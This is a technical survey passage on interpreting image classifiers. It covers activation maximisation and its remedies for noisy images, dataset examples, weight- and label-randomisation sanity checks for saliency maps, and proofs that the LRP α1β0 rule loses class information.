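The starting point matters even in this small network. With λ = 0.5 and small steps, a search from (0, 2) stalls at (1, 1), where f is only 2. A search from (0, -2) stalls at (2, -2), and one from (-1, 0) shrinks to (0, 0). None of these points is a maximum. In each case, at least one hidden neuron is inactive throughout the search. An inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero, so the gradient doesn't reflect the gain from activating that neuron.

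### Choosing the target

In a convolutional layer, a channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights to different patches of the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, an illustrated study of the image network GoogLeNet, mostly maximise whole channels. Repeating a pattern across the image raises the channel's overall activation, so a picture tiled with eyes doesn't show that the network is tuned to many eyes at once.

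For a class, one can maximise either its score or its probability. Lowering the score for "cow" also raises the probability of "horse", so an image that maximises the probability of "horse" may mainly lack cow features. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from scores, and suggest that this may be the reason, or that probabilities may be harder to maximise. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the gradient of the probability contains the probability itself as a factor. If 1,000 classes start out equally likely, this factor is 0.001, and the search hardly moves. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor but keeps the comparison with other classes.

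Maximising the score has a different weakness, because another class can score even higher on the same image. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two similar antelopes: an image that maximises "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too. The score is the better target for finding what evokes a class, while the log-probability is better for finding what distinguishes it from similar classes.

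Some recent work applies the same search to targets other than neurons, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *SALVE* (2025) maximises features from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

### Why unconstrained images look like noise

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the gradient for each value is 0.01 in size and the search shifts every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by about 15, although a person would barely notice the change. The search can therefore raise the activation more easily by making many tiny, uncoordinated changes than by drawing an object. Nguyen and colleagues show an input optimised for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. It looks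 like noise, yet the network classifies it as a bell pepper. If the search starts from a photograph, it can produce an adversarial example, such as a slightly altered photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich".

Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, both of which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but the researchers say they don't fully understand the cause. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies activation maximisation to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, reports a result consistent with this explanation. In early layers, a simple search without the usual remedies for noise produced clear images because the gradient passed back through few convolutional blocks.

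Noise of this kind is a valid result of the search, since the unit does respond to it. Researchers reject it because they want to know how the network processes inputs it might receive in practice. Every remedy therefore assumes something about what such inputs look like. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the network processes the resulting images as it does real ones.

### Smoothness and random shifts

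One common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the small network with λ = 0.5, adding a similar term, 0.5·(x1 - x2)², to the penalty moves the optimum from (3, -1) to about (1.67, 0.33). Raising x2 still lowers f, so the positive value of x2 comes entirely from the added term, which is smaller when neighbouring values are closer.

Blurring the image at every step has much the same effect as a smoothness penalty. Both also suppress real edges, which a network may well rely on. A bilateral filter reduces this damage by smoothing the image while keeping its edges. None of these remedies gives the image an overall layout. Nguyen and colleagues describe "bell pepper" images with scattered pieces of pepper. It is hard to tell from these images whether the network never learned the whole shape or whether adding more shiny green skin was just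 an easier way to raise the activation.

The program can also apply a new random shift, rotation or change of scale to the image before each step, so the search favours images that activate the unit on average across all of these transformations. This discourages noise that activates the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place. But it also assumes that the unit responds similarly to a pattern when its position or angle changes, which may be false. The assumption is reasonable for photographs of dogs, but less so for a map, where a shift of a few degrees can replace sea with land. *SALVE* combines such transformations with total variation and a squared-length penalty.

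### Searching in frequency space

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine stripes. Olah and colleagues let the search adjust the strength and position of these waves instead of the pixels, and scale the waves so that the broad ones change faster. The objective and its maxima stay the same, but the search tends to end at a different maximum. This added preference for some maxima over others is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear as a penalty term.

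Without the scaling, plain gradient steps on the frequency representation change the image just as they would in pixel space, apart from the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the frequency representation with suppressing noise, but their published loop contains no scaling. The random transformations in the same loop probably account for much of the noise suppression.

Even with scaling, the approach fails on many newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a vision transformer to make images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, the images had far more fine detail than real photographs. This did not happen with older networks such as VGG.

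Their own method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over natural images and lets the search change only the phases. The researchers chose phase because people recognise objects mainly by it. MACO needs no penalty weight and only two random alterations, cropping and added noise. However, every optimised input has the frequency content of an average photograph, so MACO can't show when a unit responds best to a blank field or to fine stripes alone. Some of the fixed energy also ends up in areas that don't affect the unit, so Fel and colleagues use the gradients from the search to make the less important areas transparent.

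An image can have plausible frequency content without representing its class. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) fed class images back into the networks that had produced them. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, assigned the intended class to only 29% of its MACO images and 21% of those from the older frequency method. Both methods maximise the intended class's score without limiting the scores of other classes, so another class can still score higher.

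### Generators and learned models of the data

A stronger remedy is to learn from data what a realistic input looks like. Montavon and colleagues replace the penalty with the logarithm of p(x), where p is a model of how probable each input is. If both models are accurate, maximising log p(class | x) + log p(x) gives the most probable input for that class. They warn that if p fits its data too closely, the search mostly maximises p and can hide the classifier's faults. To check a classifier, they prefer a loose model that does little more than favour natural colours. To learn about a subject from a classifier one already trusts, they recommend a model that fits the data more closely, so that the result stays near real data.

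Their test on handwritten digits shows that the network's response helps little in choosing between these options. They produced digits with a simple penalty, with a learned probability model and with a generator, and the network classified every one with full certainty. Only the probability model and the generator gave sharp, realistic digits.

A generator is a network that turns a short code into an image. Nguyen and colleagues use one whose code has 4,096 numbers. The search changes the code h to maximise a(G(h)) - R(h), where G(h) is the generated image, so it can return only images the generator can produce. These look much more natural, but Fel and colleagues object that one can't separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study.

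There is some evidence that the generator does not always determine what the images look like. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with their colour channels swapped. Although the generator had been trained on normal photographs, it still produced images in the swapped colours. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one. This test matters more than the generated images because it doesn't involve the generator.

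Newer methods change how the search works. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate an image that produces a high activation. This limits the results to things a prompt can describe, rendered the way Stable Diffusion draws them.

VITAL adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximising an activation. The reference images are either from the chosen class or cropped to patches that strongly activate the chosen neuron. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of the resulting images, and the 58 participants in a study found them easier to recognise than images from competing methods. This is evidence of plausibility, which the use of real reference images should increase. For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues weight the activations by their LRP relevance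 to the target, to keep out background, such as grass, that often appears alongside it. Errors in LRP can therefore affect the image, so agreement between a VITAL image and an LRP map is not independent confirmation.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) question the use of a single maximum. Any penalty implies an assumption about which inputs are likely, and a squared-length penalty corresponds to a bell curve centred on zero. But in high dimensions, the most probable point can be very different from a typical sample. If 150,528 pixel values each follow a standard bell curve, the most probable image is all zeros, a uniform grey, while nearly every image drawn at random is noise with a length close to 388.

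Their alternative is to draw samples with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(β·a(x)), where β sets how strongly the activation counts. In the small network, with β = 1 and a standard bell curve for p, the samples scatter around (3, -1) with a spread of about 1 in each direction, so they also show how far an input can stray from the optimum. For images, p is a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, and the program nudges each step towards a higher activation.

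Zhou and colleagues compared this with MACO on 100 features from DINOv3, a large vision model, at similar levels of activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The samples averaged 2.92 and the MACO images 1.92. The method is slower than MACO, and they acknowledge that a model of natural images may leave out unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

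### Units that respond to several patterns

Suppose a unit computes f = max(a·x, b·x), where a·x means a1·x1 + a2·x2, so it responds to whichever of two patterns fits the input better. With a = (3, 0), b = (0, 2) and a squared-length penalty with λ = 0.5, the objective has two peaks, one at (3, 0), where f is 9, and one at (0, 2), where f is 4. A search from (2, 1) ends at the first and a search from (1, 2) ends at the second. Either result alone would suggest that the unit depends on only one input. A better optimiser doesn't solve this problem, because a search that always found the highest peak would never reveal b.

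Olah and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Running the search from several starting images can reveal such mixtures, but in large networks, searches from different random images often end up with similar results. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend varied starting images, for example by clustering the training images and starting from the average image of each cluster.

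Olah and colleagues instead optimise several images together and add a term that rewards differences between them. For one unit, a single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly detects fur texture. Real photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. However, the term makes the images differ even if the unit responds to only one pattern, and Olah and colleagues warn that it can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. Two different images are evidence of two patterns only if both activate the unit strongly.

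### Real examples as an alternative

A simpler approach is to run a collection of real inputs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. These are certain to be realistic without a penalty. This approach can also show inputs that activate the unit less strongly, whereas optimisation normally gives only the extreme.

The main weakness of dataset examples is that things that occur together in the data also occur together in the examples. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, either the bird or the branch could be responsible. The small network has the same problem if x2 is always half of x1 in the data. Then f equals 2.5·x1, and the examples with the highest output also have the highest x2, so x2 seems to raise the output. The optimised input (3, -1) correctly shows that x2 lowers the output, but no such input occurs in the data.

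The choice of examples matters too. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) found that the photograph with the highest "Siberian husky" score in ResNet18, a small image classifier, belonged to the class "dogsled". Its method divides the data into blocks and takes the strongest example from each, so that one extreme photograph cannot determine the result. Another method is to take every example above a cutoff. Strong activations are rare, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, most of the selected examples lie just above the cutoff, and a small change to it can change much of the selection.

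A whole image may be too large an example to be informative about features in early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) finds that early features in vision transformers often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so it shows the patches that activate them most strongly instead of whole images.

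## Randomisation experiments on saliency maps

A saliency map, such as an LRP relevance map, could outline a horse and look right even if it depended only on the photograph, not the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests that can detect such maps. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels.

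### Randomising the weights

The weight test takes a trained network, one input and one class, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, compute the map again, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

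Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation (later papers call it top-down). They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see how much the map depends on each layer.

They used three similarity measures. Rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders, giving 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the average, spread and pattern of the two maps in small patches. The third measure correlates the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each block of a map.

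The result of a randomisation test can depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. For the small network from the LRP example, gradient times input gives 6 and -1. If randomisation changed the output weights from 2 and 1 to -2 and -1, the map would become -6 and 1. This reverses the order of the signed scores, so the rank correlation between the two maps is -1. If the comparison uses absolute scores, the correlation is 1 because those scores haven't changed, even though the sign of the network's output is reversed.

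Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with random noise to find out what a low similarity score looks like. All the similarity measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a value such as 0.4 reflects real similarity.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

In the second test, the experimenter reassigns the training labels at random and trains a new network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the training examples right. Because the labels are now unrelated to the images, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The experimenter then compares this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

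Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on these produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses. This test takes more computation than the weight test because it requires training a second network, but it has the advantage of comparing two trained networks.

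### Results for guided backpropagation and other methods

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The researchers randomised it in 17 blocks. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and these reached 99.2% and 98.7% accuracy respectively. They trained both designs on Fashion-MNIST as well, which has small pictures of clothing instead of digits.

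The main methods were variations on the gradient. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. Grad-CAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds up the channels and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from these two methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the input minus the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the input.

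Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM maps did too. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any network or data set, however much of the network was random. Randomising any single layer also left these maps almost unchanged. For an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights.

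For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. The rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, as did the other two measures, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone looking at the maps would have missed this because the outline stayed the same while the signs inside it were scrambled.

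The measures also gave conflicting results for Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues counted it as passing, although its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two guided methods. Whether it passed therefore depended on the measure and on how the researchers read the maps.

When the model was trained on shuffled labels, gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but for a handwritten zero they still showed positive relevance on most of the digit. In the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs changed but the digit remained easy to see.

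These results are relevant to LRP because its basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying by the input can keep the input image visible in the map whatever the weights are. On MNIST, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, and even a random gradient produces a digit-shaped map.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* by computing integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication. Leaving it out almost halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, both versions changed after randomisation,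 with a median similarity near zero. BERT represents each word as many numbers, and the researchers suggest that the multiplier's effect mostly cancels when the scores for those numbers are added up. Passing the test on text is therefore poor evidence that the same method will pass on images.

### Why an edge detector looks convincing

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It doesn't use a trained network, so randomising a network doesn't change its output. Adebayo and colleagues found that this output looked very similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird" because people recognise the bird in it, and they may then assume that the network did too.

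Some saliency methods behave like edge detectors because of how convolutional layers are built. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a single layer that applies one small filter everywhere, passes the results through ReLUs and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In an area of uniform brightness they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout.

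Suppose a one-dimensional image has brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and continues at the same levels on both sides, and a filter multiplies each pixel by -3 and its two neighbours by 2. In the flat parts the filter gives 1 or 5, so those ReLUs are active. At the first pixel with brightness 5, it gives 2 - 15 + 10 = -3, so that ReLU is inactive. The gradient of the sum of the ReLU outputs is then 1, 1, 1, -1, 4, -1, 1, 1, which marks the edge. Another filter would give different numbers, but the gradient could still vary only near the edge. The filter therefore needs no training to produce an outline. Adebayo and colleagues conjecture that the same explanation holds for many stacked layers.

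### What a pass or a failure implies

A saliency map that is the same for a trained network and a random one can't help find faults in the trained weights, but it may still show something about the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues allow for this and recommend rejecting a method only if the task requires sensitivity to what it ignores.

Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. A program could turn a network's weights into one long number and use it to generate random noise as the "map". Any change to the weights would give completely different noise, so the program would do extremely well on the test, even though its maps would contain no information about the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which offers a checklist for reporting attributions, therefore describes the two tests as necessary but not sufficient.

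The experiments are also an imperfect measure of sensitivity to the weights. A high similarity score after partial randomisation may have causes other than a bad method, and most later criticism concerns those causes.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original data sets made some methods look worse than they are. A trained network should depend on the digit in an MNIST image, and a random network may also respond mostly to the digit because the image contains nothing else. The two networks' saliency maps could then be similar and both correct. ImageNet photographs often have a similar problem, with a single object in the centre.

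They therefore built tasks for which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random network would. In one, they deleted the bottom half of each digit with a probability of one half and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. On whole digits, the guided backpropagation map for this network differed clearly from the map for a random network.

In another experiment, each image contained a digit and sometimes also a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The researchers also paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the picture from one group of classes. It was about 77% accurate.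 Both methods marked the espresso for this network but both pictures for a random network.

These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the trained weights. Their advantage over the original experiments is that the design of the task determines which object the map should highlight. But the evidence consists of example maps rather than similarity scores, and the experiments compare whole networks, so they don't show which layers the maps depend on. If the guided map for an ordinary ImageNet classifier looks the same with random weights, it can't be used to check what that network learned, even if the method works on a different task.

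Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between the two methods, since both pass once the task is suitable.

### Noise and surviving activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) give two more reasons for caution in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They had noticed that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly in the randomisation test but beat gradient methods in tests that blur the regions a map ranks highest.

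Their first explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 makes this factor about 0.5, and a covariance of zero makes it about 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance isn't negative, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM. Pure noise meets this condition. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from one input to the next that they resemble noise, so gradient maps may score well partly for this reason. A low similarity score could mean that the map responded to the new weights, or merely that it was noisy to begin with.

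The other explanation is that top-down randomisation leaves the trained weights in the lower layers until the last step. If the output of these layers doesn't depend on a patch of grass, randomising the layers above can't make the network's output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the grass no relevance before or after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights in the first 12 layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier, and randomised the rest five times. The LRP maps still gave little relevance to areas such as a lake surface, grass and skin.

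Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two activations, one ten times as large as the other, feed a neuron through random weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the large one makes a positive contribution, the small one has only about a 3% chance of contributing at least as much. In the same case, a hundred small activations together would have a 25% chance.

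Skip connections, which copy a layer's activations past one or more later layers, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer in ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. LRP can divide the relevance between the skip connection and the weighted layers. The share through the weighted layers changed a lot, but the larger share through the skip connection hardly changed. The full map therefore changed little, as it should if the network's output also changed little.

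At least four of the six authors helped to introduce LRP in 2015, so they had an interest in explaining its poor results. Their proofs can still be checked, and the ResNet example is persuasive because they measured the change in the output as well as in the map. But the argument about surviving activations applies only while some layers keep their trained weights, so it can't explain why the bone X-ray maps matched when every weight was random.

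Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a map should respond to changes in the weights. They recommend using the similarity score only to check whether randomisation affected the map, not to rank methods.

### Repaired tests and changed rankings

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Two of the four authors had also worked on the 2023 critique. The paper compared ten methods and a random control on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The methods included LRP with the ε rule and with α1β0.

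One change is to randomise from the input layer upwards, which destroys the trained features first. In both orders, randomising a single layer reduced the accuracy of the ImageNet networks to chance. But the maps changed faster in the bottom-up order, and the gaps between methods shrank. LRP with the α1β0 rule, which provably loses information from later layers, had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation. It and guided backpropagation both did better in the bottom-up order, but the ranking of the methods barely changed. Both orders end with a completely random network, so the order mainly affects the scores before the last layer is randomised.

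A second version of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), Smooth MPRT, reduces noise by averaging the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them. This raised the similarity scores of gradient methods considerably but hardly affected guided backpropagation or α1β0. The noise had therefore favoured gradient methods, but removing it narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging also adds two settings, the noise level and the number of copies, which Hedström and colleagues warn may be hard to tune for climate data.

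Efficient MPRT measures the relative change in a map's entropy after every layer has been randomised, instead of comparing the maps directly. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the result is (3 - 2)/2 = 0.5. This assumes that a random network should have a more disordered map.

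This version changed the ranking most, putting guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best across all the networks and data sets. The random control ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings LRP with the ε rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked even lower.

Entropy also ignores where the scores are, so the new ranking isn't a correction of the old one. If all the relevance in a map moved from a bird's head to the sky without changing in value, the entropy would stay the same and the result would be zero. A faithful map of a random network also needn't be more disordered than the original map.

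Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each version of the test was by checking whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Averaged over 16 combinations of network, data set and group of methods, the original test scored 0.61, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65. These improvements are modest, and each new version did worse than the original in four of the 16 cases.

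They conclude that the maps from every method they tried changed at least somewhat, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no test, but Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change for guided backpropagation. The two groups used different networks and scaled the maps differently. The test itself is also a problem, because someone has to decide how much change counts as a yes.

### Object detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues extended the tests to three object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. They tried guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on 15 photographs. They scored the maps by eye out of 7, using six criteria such as whether the map for the random network looked like the output of an edge detector.

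All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5, but both versions of guided backpropagation scored only 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method.

Guided backpropagation got a perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method never sets anything to zero and becomes the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the random network produced maps with a checkerboard pattern. The grid moved across the image, but SSIM remained high because the patterns were alike. The experiment used few photographs and its scores were based on visual judgement, so it is weak evidence about which detector is easiest to explain. It does show that a pass on one architecture may not carry over to another, even when the method has the same name.

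### Running and reporting the test now

The clearest test compares maps from the trained network with maps from a completely random one, because the random network has no trained features that could explain a similarity. The test should use several sets of random weights and many inputs. Randomising layer by layer can also show which layers a map depends on, but the user should report how much the output changed. If randomising a layer hardly affects the class scores, a map that hardly changes is not evidence against the method.

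Results from partial randomisation can be hard to interpret. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method for explaining why a network treats two inputs as similar, and reports top-down, bottom-up and single-layer randomisation side by side. Randomising one layer alone left a rank correlation of 0.92 between the original and new maps, while the top-down and bottom-up figures for the same layer were 0.02 and -0.18. Anyone who saw only the 0.92 might have rejected the method as insensitive to the network's weights.

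*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, by randomising only the last three layers of VGG16. It describes this test as a complementary diagnostic because the test has known shortcomings. For plain gradient maps, similarity was 0.19 on the edge-direction measure, 0.35 on SSIM and 0.42 on rank correlation. A report should give more than one measure, since the same maps can look twice as similar on one as on another.

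*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and defines the change in a map as one minus the absolute correlation. This measure would be zero if every score in the map changed sign. It is better to keep the signs wherever they have a meaning and to report signed and absolute results separately. To scale the maps, Hedström and colleagues divide each one by the root mean square of its scores, which varies less than the largest score.

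The results also need baselines. A random map shows how well noise would do on the chosen measure, and an edge detector shows how much similarity the image alone can produce. For methods that multiply by the input, including LRP's basic rule, Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise computing the map with and without the multiplication. If there is time to train another network, using a second task on the same images, like Yona and Greenfeld's digits and shapes, tests whether the map depends on the task. Each LRP rule needs its own test, since passing with ε doesn't show that α1β0 would pass.

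## Mathematical results on backward propagation rules

A randomisation test can show that a map hardly changes when the later layers are randomised, but not why. For the α1β0 rule, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) traces the cause to the arithmetic, proving that repeated use of the rule brings different starting points closer together. In a deep network, the maps for "cat" and "dog" can therefore end up almost the same.

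### How the starting class disappears

A matrix can represent the α1β0 step between two layers, with one column for each neuron in the upper layer. Each column lists the fractions of that neuron's relevance that go to each neuron in the lower layer. These fractions are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the columns are always (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). To explain the first class, we start with all the relevance on the first output neuron, or (1, 0). To explain the second class, we start with (0, 1). After one layer, (1, 0) becomes (0.7, 0.3). In the next layer, the first neuron receives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.61 and the second receives 0.39.

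| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Difference in first value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.0081 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.0024 |

Both starting divisions of relevance approach (0.571, 0.429), the only division that this matrix leaves unchanged. The difference between them is multiplied by 0.3 at each layer.

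Multiplying the five matrices gives a matrix with the columns (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). If the columns were exact multiples of each other, the matrix would have rank one and would turn every starting vector into the same vector, apart from its scale and sign. Rescaling a map for display would then remove the difference in scale.

In a real network, each layer has its own matrix, which depends on the weights and on the activations for the current input. The final pattern therefore varies between images, but it comes mostly from the layers nearest the input and depends little on the later layers, which determine the class. The α1β0 map of a network with a single output can be just as insensitive to the later weights, even though there is no second class to compare.

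### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem is that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if their sizes stay below some fixed bound and the matrices converge to a limit with no all-zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no non-zero entry in the same row, which here means that two neurons send their relevance to entirely separate neurons below.

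Sixt and colleagues prove this by tracking the largest angle between the columns of the product. Each new column is a non-negative combination of the old ones, so it lies between them and the angle can't grow. They show that the angle shrinks to zero except in the excluded cases. The simplest excluded case is a matrix with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never mixes the two neurons' relevance.

Fully connected layers meet the conditions, but convolutions with 1×1 filters do not. They never mix different positions in the image, so relevance converges only within each position. Larger filters overlap, so they mix positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does.

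The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many layers, so it doesn't alone establish how much information a 16-layer network loses. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with roughly the layer sizes of VGG-16. When the matrices were non-negative, the product's columns became identical, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications.

### Measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

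They introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC) to measure the loss in real networks. It replaces the relevance at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers, propagates both down to an earlier layer and computes the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means the two results point in the same direction. In the worked example, the starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, which rises to 0.84 after one layer and 0.99999 after five.

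The experiments used 200 ImageNet photographs, with five random vectors for each. Apart from LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT, a method that measures contributions against a reference input, the methods in the main comparison reached a cosine of at least 0.99 in general, though α5β4 converged less on VGG-16:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | No convergence | No convergence |
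| DeepLIFT | No convergence | No convergence |
| α1β0 | Fast convergence | Fast convergence |
| α2β1 | Convergence | Convergence |
| α5β4 | Weaker convergence | Considerable convergence |

Sixt and colleagues compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable. Randomising the weights of VGG-16 from the top down separated the methods into the same two groups, and the converging methods' maps stayed similar to the originals even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.

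Randomising the last layer sometimes made the class score negative, which reversed the sign of the entire α1β0 map. The researchers therefore compared each original map with both the new map and its sign-reversed version, and kept the higher similarity. This is reasonable for testing whether the pattern survives, but it means a similarity near 1 doesn't imply that the signed scores were the same.

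The CSC results are harder to dismiss than the SSIM results. Binder and colleagues' objection that trained features survive partial randomisation doesn't apply to CSC, which changes only the relevance, not the network. But like a randomisation test, CSC can't show that a method is faithful, because noise would pass it too.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed a programming error in the 2018 randomisation experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. The error had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The original finding that these maps never changed was therefore too strong, although the corrected maps still don't change when only the last layer is randomised.

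### Negative relevance

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights move relevance between the two, which prevents convergence. To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the exchange and left the rest of the method unchanged. The altered version converged on VGG-16, as expected from the theory. On ResNet-50, numerical errors made the measurement unreliable in the first layers.

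If the earlier matrix instead has negative entries, with columns (1.4, -0.4) and (-0.4, 1.4), each column still sums to 1. Two layers then turn the start (1, 0) into (2.12, -1.12) and the start (0, 1) into (-1.12, 2.12). The difference between the two results now grows by a factor of 1.8 per layer, so the starting class remains obvious.

The values also grow, which can make a large network's map hard to read. On VGG-16, the α5β4 rule retained more information than α2β1 did, but its maps were noisier. Some negative relevance is not enough to prevent convergence, as α2β1 shows. In simulations, chains of matrices with a small negative part still converged.

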